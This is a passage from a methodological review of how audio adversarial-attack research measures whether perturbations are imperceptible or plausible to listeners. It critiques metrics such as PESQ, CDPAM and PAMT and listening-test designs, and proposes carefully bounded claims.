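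CDPAM builds on the data most relevant to whether listeners can detect a change. For *A Differentiable Perceptual Audio Metric Learned from Just Noticeable Differences* (2020), Manocha, Finkelstein and colleagues played pairs of 2.5-second speech clips to people on Mechanical Turk and asked whether the two were exactly the same. The changes included noise, echo, compression, altered frequency balance, pops and dropouts. After each answer, a program estimated the strength of change at which that person was equally likely to answer "same" or "different", and used it for the next pair. They call this strength the just-noticeable difference. They collected about 55,000 answers, split almost evenly between "same" and "different", and trained a neural network to predict them.

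The resulting measure, DPAM, was much better than PESQ at judging small differences. In one set of recordings, listeners had chosen which of two subtly different versions was closer to a reference, with the differences at high frequencies. DPAM agreed with them 87.7% of the time and PESQ only 38.1%, below the 50% expected from guessing. PESQ did better on larger simulated changes, with 86.1% agreement to DPAM's 71.8%.

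CDPAM, the successor to DPAM, is meant to cover both small and large differences. In *CDPAM*, Manocha, Jin and colleagues (2021) trained a network first on about 100,000 artificial examples, then on the "same or different" answers, and finally on about 30,000 judgements of which of two sounds was closer to a third. The last stage improved the network's correlation with ratings in two sets of recordings with larger differences, but lowered it from 0.79 to 0.65 in the set with subtle high-frequency differences. In that set, CDPAM agreed with the listeners' choices 75.9% of the time, less often than DPAM. A measure that is better for general use may therefore be worse near the limit of hearing, where adversarial perturbations matter most.

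The speech-regression score comes from *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (Duan, Qu and colleagues, 2023). Duan and colleagues made 90 altered speech clips: 30 with noise, 30 with changed pitch or rhythm, and 30 with added sounds such as wind, engines or animals. Thirty students with no reported hearing problems rated, from 1 to 7, how similar each clip sounded to its original. The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict the ratings from features of the audio.

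The table uses Spearman's rank correlation to show how well four measures ranked the clips. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order. The total size of the perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared samples. It should correlate negatively with similarity, because larger changes should sound less similar.

| Measure | Noise only | Added everyday sounds | Changed pitch or rhythm | All 90 clips |
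|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNR | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Total size of the perturbation | −0.93 | −0.28 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| NISQA, a learned quality score | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.14 |
| Speech-regression score | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

For noise, the size of the perturbation ranked the clips better than the speech-regression score did. Size failed when different kinds of change were mixed, because people don't judge wind, hiss and a raised voice on the same scale. A simple measure like size may therefore be adequate for comparing strengths of one kind of perturbation, but not for comparing different kinds.

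The 0.92 correlation for the speech-regression score is probably too high. Duan and colleagues trained the model on ratings from this study and do not mention keeping any clips out of training for the comparison. A flexible model can fit 90 ratings closely without predicting ratings of new clips as well. The top rating also meant that the speakers sounded very similar, so a listener could give it despite hearing noise behind the voice.

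### A comparison on altered music

Liu, Sang and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these comparisons with listeners in *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack*. They made 18,000 pairs of original and altered ten-second music clips. Two hundred volunteers, 50 of them with a background in music, listened in quiet places on their own headphones. At least five people rated each pair from 1 ("identical") to 5 ("dissimilar").

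In a second test, volunteers heard an original and two of its six altered versions and chose the version closer to the original. Six versions make 15 pairs, so 3,000 originals gave 45,000 trials. Each version's score was the number of times listeners chose it.

Liu and colleagues used these scores to test existing measures and their own, PAMT (Perceptually-Aligned MERT Transformer). PAMT starts from MERT, a neural network trained on music, and adds a smaller network trained to place an original clip and its altered version close together and unrelated clips far apart. The distance between two recordings is the distance between their average positions. Liu and colleagues stopped the training when agreement with listeners no longer improved, so human ratings influenced these positions only indirectly.

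| Measure | Rank correlation with listeners' choices |
|---|---|
| CDPAM | 0.22 |
| SNR | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q | 0.31 |
| Fréchet Audio Distance, four versions | 0.33 to 0.44 |
| PAMT | 0.65 |

If the scores roughly follow bell curves, these correlations imply that, for two altered clips chosen at random, PAMT's scores would match listeners' judgments of which was closer to its original about 73% of the time. The figure would be 59% for the SNR and 57% for CDPAM, compared with 50% for guessing. PAMT is clearly the best of the group on these recordings, but it would still get more than a quarter of such comparisons wrong.

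We can learn less about adversarial perturbations from the comparison than the paper's title suggests. The six kinds of change were two kinds of random noise, noise in a single frequency band, pitch shifts, speed changes, and compression of the difference between loud and soft passages. None was optimised to mislead a particular machine, and optimised perturbations can have a less regular pattern. PAMT also received the settings of each change during training, such as the size of a pitch shift, but an optimised perturbation has no such simple description.

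The SNR is also misleading for changes in pitch or speed. If music plays 1% faster, the end of a ten-second clip arrives 100 milliseconds early, and the waveform no longer lines up with the original. Subtracting one from the other leaves a difference with roughly twice the power of the original, an SNR of −3 dB, even though the music sounds almost the same. The SNR doesn't have this problem when a small signal is added to an otherwise unchanged recording.

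CDPAM was also tested on changes unlike those in its training data, since Manocha and colleagues had trained it on speech and without changes in pitch or speed. PAMT was trained on the six kinds of change used in the test. Its lead over CDPAM might shrink or disappear on noisy speech.

Liu and colleagues also describe their data inconsistently. They report using 1,000 different tracks for the ratings but 3,000 "reference tracks" for the choices. They may have taken three clips from each track, which would explain both numbers. If so, clips from the same track could have been in both the training and test data, which would make the test easier.

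### Why a ranking does not give a threshold

A measure can correctly rank altered recordings by how often listeners detect the change without showing which ones people can tell from the original. Suppose four altered recordings have detection rates of 50%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and a measure assigns them distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank correlation is perfect, but it would also be perfect if the detection rates were 90%, 95%, 98% and 100%, when people would easily hear every change.

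The choices in the music study have this limitation. Listeners picked the closer of two altered versions, so a version that won all five of its comparisons was the best of six but could still have sounded plainly different from the original. Pitch shifts in that study could be as large as five semitones, which raises every frequency by a third. Listeners can easily judge that a faint hiss is closer to the original than such a shift, but that judgment reveals little about whether they can hear the hiss. Liu and colleagues also report that PAMT scores 81.2% on a standard measure of accuracy when separating noticeable changes from imperceptible ones, but comparisons between altered versions cannot show where that boundary lies.

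DPAM and CDPAM come closer to estimating a threshold because their training data includes people's answers about whether two clips were the same. But the just-noticeable difference in those data is the strength at which a person answers "different" half the time, which is not the limit of hearing. In Qin and colleagues' study, listeners called 15% of identical pairs different. If the listeners for DPAM and CDPAM did the same, they would be right 67.5% of the time on average when judging equal numbers of identical pairs and pairs changed by the just-noticeable difference. Guessing would give 50%. A bias towards answering "same" would also raise a listener's apparent threshold.

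To turn a measure into a detection limit, researchers would need to play perturbations of several strengths to listeners and find the value of the measure at which the detection rate rises above a tolerated level, such as 55%. They would then need to check that this value also holds for other voices, kinds of perturbation and listening conditions. Judging by Vadillo and Santana's sound examples, the −32 dB limit would have failed such a check.

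### How a measure inherits its raters' conditions

A measure fitted to human answers predicts what people like the raters would answer, on similar equipment and at similar volumes. Participants in the DPAM study set their volume at the start by comparing loud and soft sounds, and were asked not to change it afterwards. This kept each person's volume steady but did not make it the same for everyone. The network learned from answers given at many unknown volumes, so its output reflects a mixture of them.

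The calculation usually leaves out playback volume as well. PESQ adjusts both recordings to a common level before comparing them. Manocha and colleagues randomly lowered the volume of CDPAM's training clips by up to 20 dB so that volume would not affect the result. Discounting volume is sensible for judging general quality, but the score then stays the same even when turning up the volume makes a hiss in a pause audible. Models that calculate masking thresholds at least require an assumed playback level, which researchers can change.

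The range of frequencies tested also matters. Liu and colleagues reduced all their music to 16,000 samples per second, which removes everything above 8 kHz. Even with very good headphones, their volunteers could not have judged how audible a perturbation at 12 kHz would be.

Average ratings also hide the few listeners who hear a change, so even a measure that predicted the averages perfectly would miss them. To predict whether anyone can hear a change, a measure would have to be trained on the best listeners' answers, collected at the volume and on the equipment that let them detect the most changes.

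### Why optimising against a measure can spoil it

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. De Oliveira, Welker and colleagues demonstrated this with PESQ. They trained speech noise-removal software to score as high as possible on PESQ, and called it the "PESQetarian". On a standard set of noisy recordings, it raised the average score from 1.97 to 3.82, which would have ranked among the best published results. Ten audio experts then rated its output below every other version they heard, including the untreated noisy recordings, probably because the software had added high-pitched sounds.

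A second version of the software had to achieve a high PESQ score while distorting the speech as much as possible. It learned to put a loud click at the start of each file. De Oliveira and colleagues found that making only the first sample of each noisy recording very large raised the average score from 1.97 to 3.46. The click makes the whole file seem much louder when PESQ adjusts the levels, so PESQ underestimates the noise in the rest of the file. A later step multiplies the click itself by zero, so PESQ ignores it. Estimating the level differently could prevent this, but the original PESQetarian had exploited other weaknesses.

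These are extreme cases, because real noise-removal systems rarely train on PESQ alone. The 2026 study by de Oliveira and colleagues examined systems in which PESQ was one of several training goals. In one system, the strongest use of PESQ raised the PESQ score from 2.91 to 3.73. Twelve audio experts compared pairs of recordings in a soundproof booth, using the same model of headphones at a fixed volume. They generally preferred the systems trained without PESQ.

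The same thing can happen when someone adjusts a perturbation to stay below a limit on a similarity measure. The adjustment favours changes that affect the machine strongly and the measure weakly, and people will hear some of these changes. A low distance is then much weaker evidence that a change is inaudible than it would be for ordinary noise, which nobody has selected for its effect on the measure. Newer quality scores learned by neural networks are also vulnerable. *Attacking UTMOS* (2026) examines the robustness of one such score, and according to *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026), an inaudible change can raise a learned score by a full point.

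Researchers can reduce the problem by reporting a measure that was not used to make the recordings, provided it differs enough from the one that was. Many speech-enhancement papers report three scores, CSIG, CBAK and COVL, alongside PESQ. All three include PESQ in their formulas, and de Oliveira and colleagues found that it dominates each of them, so good scores on all four may add little to a good PESQ score alone.

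### Calculated measures in two papers from 2026

In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) keep the SNR at or above 27 dB, which they say ensures "nearly imperceptible" changes. For about four hours of altered Polish speech, they report an average STOI of 0.97 and an average PESQ of 3.0, on a scale they give as about −0.5 to 4.5. They found that the perturbation's energy varied little over time, and they describe the perturbation as a steady background hiss. They base their perceptual analysis on these calculations and report no listening test in it.

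The STOI score is good evidence that people would still understand the words. It is weak evidence about the pauses, because the usual version of STOI leaves out parts of the original that are more than 40 dB below its loudest point. The PESQ score is less reassuring, and Nafez and colleagues attribute the loss mainly to noise in the silences between words. They concede that the perturbations "may be faintly audible during pauses".

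The hiss may be more than faintly audible. If the speech plays at an average of 65 dB, a perturbation 27 dB weaker is at 38 dB. If its energy is spread evenly up to 8 kHz, the critical band around 4 kHz, which is about 800 Hz wide, receives a tenth of it, so the level in that band is 28 dB. The average threshold in quiet at that frequency is −3.4 dB, so in a silent pause the hiss would be about 31 dB above the threshold. Noise in the room or in the original recording could still hide the hiss, and the Polish recordings came from volunteers with varied equipment and surroundings. But for a clean recording in a quiet room, an SNR of 27 dB doesn't justify calling a steady hiss nearly imperceptible.

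*Beyond Waveform Robustness* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relies on several automatic measures and a small listening test. Three learned quality scores, including UTMOS, were only slightly lower for the altered speech (2.95 to 3.59) than for the original speech (3.07 to 3.76). These scores are calculated from a file without comparing it to its original, so at best they indicate whether the file sounds bad on its own.

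Liao and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.9733 between the spectrograms of one original and its altered version. A spectrogram shows how much energy a recording has at each frequency and moment. A high correlation is to be expected, because any two versions of a sentence share the same words, pauses and main frequencies, which account for most of the pattern. If the levels in the original spectrogram have a standard deviation of 15 dB and the alteration adds unrelated differences, a correlation of 0.9733 corresponds to differences with a standard deviation of about 3.5 dB, which could well be audible. One example also cannot represent the whole set, and readers cannot judge the figure without the correlations for changes that people can and cannot hear.

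The listening test is more informative. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the pairs indistinguishable, and when they heard altered clips alone, they found no significant distortion in 92%. But Liao and colleagues don't mention any pairs of identical clips, so the 86% could mean either that the changes were inaudible or that volunteers tended to answer "indistinguishable" when unsure. They acknowledge that imperceptibility is "difficult to fully characterize with automatic metrics alone" and call for larger listening studies in more varied surroundings.

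## Testing for plausibility and other weaker claims

Listening tests cannot establish that a change is imperceptible, and calculated measures cannot replace listeners, so researchers who want a testable claim have to make a weaker one. Travers and colleagues propose plausibility. They call an altered sample plausible if and only if people trained to recognise abnormal inputs for a particular application think it could have come through a natural channel, such as a noisy phone line.

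The intended application is a bank that identifies customers by their voices. An employee who investigates a suspicious login may listen to the recording, but has no clean copy to compare it with. An easily heard hiss won't give an attacker away if it sounds like a bad line, but a pop song will, because a customer wouldn't log in with one.

Travers and colleagues point out that an imperceptible change is always plausible, but the reverse does not hold. Someone who cannot tell an altered recording from the original has no reason to judge the two differently, whereas the hiss is plausible but audible. The argument assumes that the original was plausible. A pop song would be implausible to the bank with or without an imperceptible change.

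Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had already separated changes that nobody can detect from inputs that merely avoid suspicion. They argue that researchers should start from what a real attacker needs, and in two of their examples the attacker doesn't need an undetectable change. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can visibly crop the picture, because the viewers only want to watch the fight. Someone who targets a voice assistant may need audio that seems innocuous, such as an advertisement, but only if a person is listening and the assistant doesn't confirm the command aloud.

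Travers and colleagues consider plausibility easier to test because it is tied to one application. A bank, for example, has a limited group of investigators who listen to familiar kinds of calls, so researchers have fewer listeners and situations to cover. This helps, but a test still samples only some of those investigators. Unlike a test of imperceptibility, a test of plausibility also needs a representative set of genuine recordings, because people sometimes judge even genuine ones abnormal.

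### The online study

Travers and colleagues tested plausibility on Mechanical Turk, with lightly trained workers standing in for investigators. Each worker first heard six samples with their expected ratings. Two were genuine, two contained obvious added tones, and two had been altered by an established method. The workers then rated 30 samples as normal, abnormal or unsure. The researchers avoided the usual labels "clean" and "noisy" because genuine recordings can be noisy, and a clean recording of a song is still suspicious in a voice check.

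The researchers used three plain tones as checks. They rejected anyone who called a tone normal, admitted to answering at random or could not hear the samples. They accepted 119 of 150 submissions. The tone checks are fairly weak. A person who picks among the three ratings at random avoids "normal" on all three tones 30% of the time, and a person who calls everything abnormal always passes the tone checks.

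The table shows how often the remaining workers chose "abnormal". The strong versions allowed changes 100 times as large as the stealthier ones, a difference of 40 dB.

| Samples | Rated abnormal |
|---|---|
| Speech with added tones | 94.4% |
| Commands masked by songs | 93.7% |
| Feature-matching method, strong version | 75.6% |
| The study's own method, strong version | 61.8% |
| Established method, strong version | about 49% |
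| Noisy genuine recordings | 46.2% |
| Randomly chosen genuine recordings | 30.0% |

The "about 49%" follows from the paper's other figures. Workers rated these samples normal 5 percentage points more often than the noisy genuine recordings, and were unsure about only 1.7% of them.

Workers rated the stealthier samples normal much more often. They rated samples from the established method and the study's own method normal almost as often as clean genuine recordings (within 4.75 percentage points), and at least 13.74 points more often than the randomly chosen genuine recordings. They rated samples from the feature-matching method abnormal 6.23 points more often than those from the study's own method, but these samples still did significantly better than the random recordings.

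### What the ratings depend on

Altered speech sounded more normal than real speech, probably because Travers and colleagues chose source recordings that were not overly noisy but did not screen the random recordings in the same way. The comparison with clean genuine recordings is therefore fairer, and a comparison with the same recordings before alteration would be fairer still.

The choice of genuine recordings for comparison can also change whether altered audio is judged plausible. Workers called the strong samples from the established method abnormal about as often as noisy genuine recordings, but much more often than random ones. Travers and colleagues cite these samples as evidence that clearly audible changes can be plausible. That is true for a bank whose calls are mostly noisy, but less convincing for one whose calls resemble the random recordings.

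The paper describes only two genuine recordings of each kind, so the 238 ratings from 119 workers for each kind all concern the same two recordings. If the share of abnormal ratings varies between genuine recordings with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the average for two recordings has a standard error of 14 points, compared with about 3 points for 50. Adding genuine recordings would have improved the estimate far more than adding workers, and the study could have included more by giving different workers different recordings.

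Context probably explains most of the result for the song-masked commands. In a test about voice authentication, 93.7% of ratings were "abnormal", whereas Travers and colleagues note that slightly over 60% of listeners noticed noise in such files in an earlier survey by the attack's developers. The voice authentication test included no unaltered songs, which workers would probably also have called abnormal, so its result doesn't show whether anyone heard the alteration. It does show that a song is a poor way to disguise a command in this setting.

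Every worker heard the samples in the same order, which the researchers had randomised once. A faint hiss may seem normal right after a loud tone but suspicious after several clean voices. Adding workers cannot average out such an effect if they all hear the same sequence. Each worker should get a separate random order.

The definition also requires trained listeners, and six examples are very little training. The test is still enough to show that songs are easy to spot, since an experienced investigator would presumably notice them too. But it is weak evidence that the stealthier samples would get past someone who has heard thousands of real calls.

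### Does equipment matter?

Travers and colleagues agree that claiming imperceptibility would require a soundproof room and controlled headphones. They consider an online study adequate because they regard variation in listening conditions as "irrelevant for plausibility". This is reasonable for a song or a loud tone, which people recognise on almost any device, but doubtful for the stealthier samples, because a faint warble that is inaudible through laptop speakers may sound unnatural through good headphones.

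Suppose a quarter of the workers have good headphones and call an altered sample abnormal 60% of the time, while the others do so 10% of the time. The average is 22.5%, which is lower than the 30% for random genuine recordings, but a fraud team with good headphones would still usually flag the sample. Good headphones might also make listeners more critical of genuine recordings, so researchers would need to compare altered and genuine recordings separately for each device.

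*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* gives some evidence that equipment matters. Its listeners made out far more of the hidden commands through headphones than through laptop speakers, although practice may explain some of the difference. This matters because noise in a song could come from a poor copy or a bad connection, but an unexplained voice is much more suspicious.

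Equipment is irrelevant only if the verdict stays the same across the devices that investigators might use. Travers and colleagues could have examined this by asking workers which device they used and reporting ratings by device type.

### When "plausible" means "not obviously fake"

*GhostPrefix* uses a looser idea of plausibility, because its listeners had no training and didn't know that any clips were altered. On a scale from 1 (completely artificial) to 5 (completely natural), they rated genuine sounds 4.1 on average and three groups of altered sounds 2.4, 2.6 and 2.9. On a second scale, where 5 means clearly artificial or manipulated, the genuine sounds averaged 1.7 and the altered ones 2.8 to 3.4.

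The paper concludes that the altered sounds can plausibly blend into everyday settings because their ratings fell well short of "clearly artificial". But a naturalness score of 3 means "unsure" and 2 means "mostly artificial", so the averages lean towards artificial. Individual ratings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.5, so some listeners probably found the sounds natural. The results support the claim that many people would not be certain the sounds were fake, but not the stronger claim that the sounds pass as genuine, even among listeners with no reason to be suspicious.

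The group with the highest SNR relative to the everyday sounds it imitated, 25.1 dB, received the lowest naturalness rating. Three groups are too few to establish a pattern, but closeness to a natural sound did not guarantee that people found the result natural.

### Claiming that nobody understands the hidden words

Researchers who cannot show that a perturbation is inaudible can still claim that listeners don't understand the hidden message. They usually test this by asking people to transcribe what they hear, as described earlier, but failure to transcribe the words is weaker evidence than it seems.

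In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied speech so heavily distorted that no listener in earlier research could transcribe it. These clips were whole phrases made hard to understand, unlike recordings with a small signal added. They recruited 100 people for each of five experiments and asked them to choose between two answers instead of transcribing the speech, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

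When people heard a distorted phrase forwards and backwards, they picked the version containing English 70.6% of the time. They also chose the next word of a familiar phrase, such as "milk" after "It is no use crying over spilled", correctly 67.6% of the time. Another experiment showed the choices only after the clip had finished, to rule out the possibility that seeing the answers had helped people hear the words. Accuracy was 69.8% on trials in which people played the clip only once.

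In the last experiment, the clips contained sums such as "six minus two", and people chose the right answer 64.6% of the time. They were right 67.8% of the time even on trials where hearing only "minus" and choosing the smaller number would have led to the wrong answer.

A person who cannot write down a command may therefore know that someone is speaking, or catch enough to guess what the device will do. This matters most when the message comes from a small set, such as commands to unlock a door or dial a number. The results don't show that people would understand the much fainter messages in most adversarial recordings. Lepori and Firestone say that messages embedded in normal speech seem particularly hard to decipher.

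A claim about understanding should therefore be tested by asking listeners to choose between possible messages. Yakura and Sakuma's survey offered eight phrases, and for five of the six recordings only one or two of the 25 listeners chose correctly. If listeners who did not understand the message guessed, a paper could use a result of two correct answers to claim with reasonable confidence that at most about 12% of listeners understand the message, but not that none do.

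### Claiming that a change is harder to hear than before

A relative claim compares two altered versions. Qin and colleagues make a well-worded one about their recordings designed to survive playback. They report that listeners found the versions limited by a hearing model significantly less perceptible than those without the limit, but significantly more perceptible than clean audio. The comparison with clean audio keeps readers from taking the improvement as evidence that the changes cannot be heard.

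Relative claims are easier to test because the same person can hear both versions on the same equipment at the same volume. *From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* also gave every kind of added noise the same energy, so none could seem quieter just because it was weaker. Its listeners used headphones or loudspeakers and heard each noise together with the original recording, which can mask the noise.

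Which of two perturbations is easier to hear still depends on listening conditions, and turning up the volume may reverse the result. Almost any careful method will be less audible than one that adds a loud buzz, so a paper should compare its method with the least audible earlier one that has the same effect on the machine.

### Claiming that the quality is acceptable

*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable*, from November 2026, aims only to keep recordings usable and disclaims true imperceptibility. Twenty volunteers compared altered sentences with the originals, using headphones or other good equipment in a quiet place. For the paper's own method, they rated sound quality at 3.01 out of 5 (95% confidence interval 2.73 to 3.29), how well the words came through at 4.32, and how closely the voice matched the speaker's at 3.87.

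The scores for words and voice are good evidence that listeners can still follow what someone says in the recordings. The claim about sound quality has weaker support. The paper uses a rule from earlier research that noise is acceptable when the average rating exceeds 3, and its average exceeds 3 by only 0.01. The confidence interval extends well below 3, and the test used only four sentences.

The scale is also a problem, because opinion scores normally come from a five-point scale, as in *CloneShield* (2025), but the November 2026 test used one from 0 to 5. Converting its scores evenly to a scale from 1 to 5 turns 3.01 into 3.41. Every altered version in the test then passes, including one that the paper describes as almost preventing listeners from recognising the words. People don't use scales that evenly, but the example shows that a pass mark from one scale has no clear meaning on another.

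Whether a method passes also depends on the panel and the recordings. Volunteers in the same test gave the method from *E2E-VGuard* a score of 2.67, which fails the rule. In its own listening test, *E2E-VGuard* reports 3.52 for three samples and calls the distortion acceptable. The scales and samples may explain the difference, but the standard needs to specify more than a minimum score if the same method can both pass and fail. It would help to include unaltered recordings and report how much lower the altered ones score.

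Acceptable quality also differs from unchanged quality. In *Attacking UTMOS*, 14 people rated 80 samples, including originals and versions altered in ways meant to preserve quality. The altered samples' ratings differed from the originals' by far more than chance could explain, and the paper concludes that the alterations did not fully preserve quality. Many of the altered samples might still have been good enough for a phone call.

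*SceneGuard* (Sang and Liu, 2025) goes further and adds noise that people are meant to hear. To protect speakers from voice cloning, it mixes speech with sounds that suit the setting, such as airport noise for a recording made in an airport. The speech has 10 to 100 times the power of the noise. To support its claim that the speech remains usable, the paper reports calculated intelligibility and a speech recogniser's error rate of 3.6%.

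Those figures suggest that people could follow the words, but only listeners can judge plausibility, meaning whether the noise sounds natural. Plausibility also depends on context. Sang and Liu took their test speech from audiobooks, where airport noise is strange, though it is unremarkable in a voice message from a departure lounge.

### Where the strict standard is still needed

Travers and colleagues call the focus on imperceptibility a "red herring". Their argument is good for a bank investigator who never hears the original, but weaker when listeners have it. A song, film or podcast may exist in thousands of copies, and the two sides in a legal dispute may each hold a recording of the same conversation. A listener who switches between copies can hear a change that would seem natural in either copy alone.

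The strict standard also matters when people care about the sound itself. A singer who alters a new album to prevent voice cloning wants it to sound exactly as recorded. Added noise that sounds like a café would be plausible but would still spoil the album. The strict standard matters for archives too, because their users may examine a recording for details that nobody considered important when it was stored.

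Imperceptibility also has a practical advantage, because an imperceptible change will not make a recording less plausible in any setting, whereas researchers have to test plausibility again for each new use. A claim of imperceptibility is also easier to refute, because one listener who reliably hears the change is enough. Defenders of a plausibility claim can always say that the critic chose unusually clean genuine recordings for comparison.

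### How to word a bounded claim

Researchers can keep the strict comparison with the original and limit the claim to the conditions they tested. For a hypothetical study of 20 recorded sentences, the claim might read:

> Listeners aged 18 to 30 with hearing thresholds of 15 dB HL or better up to 8 kHz had an hour of practice with stronger versions of the perturbation. They heard the speech at 76 dBA through wired headphones with a published frequency response, in a room with background noise below NR 10. In an ABX test with the original, their average detection rate was below 55%, with 95% confidence.

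This gives readers the listeners, playback level, equipment and task, and the amount of detection the researchers were willing to tolerate. As calculated earlier, a limit of 55% requires about 610 independent trials. The result supports the claim only if listeners give at most 314 correct answers, or 51.5%. The study would need more trials if it reused the same people and sentences, and the paper should still report individual scores.

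A claim about plausibility needs different details. For the bank, it might read:

> Fraud investigators with at least a year's experience listened to recordings one at a time through their office headsets at their usual volume, which averaged 70 dBA. The share they called abnormal was less than 5 percentage points higher for altered recordings than for unaltered versions of the same recordings (95% confidence).

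For plausibility, the tolerated rate is the difference between how often investigators judge altered and genuine calls abnormal, because even genuine calls sometimes sound abnormal. Each investigator should hear only one version of a recording, so that the test does not become a direct comparison. If investigators judge 20% of both kinds abnormal, the researchers need about 790 independent ratings of each kind for an 80% chance of supporting the claim. With 238 of each, the number Travers and colleagues had for two recordings, they could expect to rule out only differences of about 9 percentage points or more.
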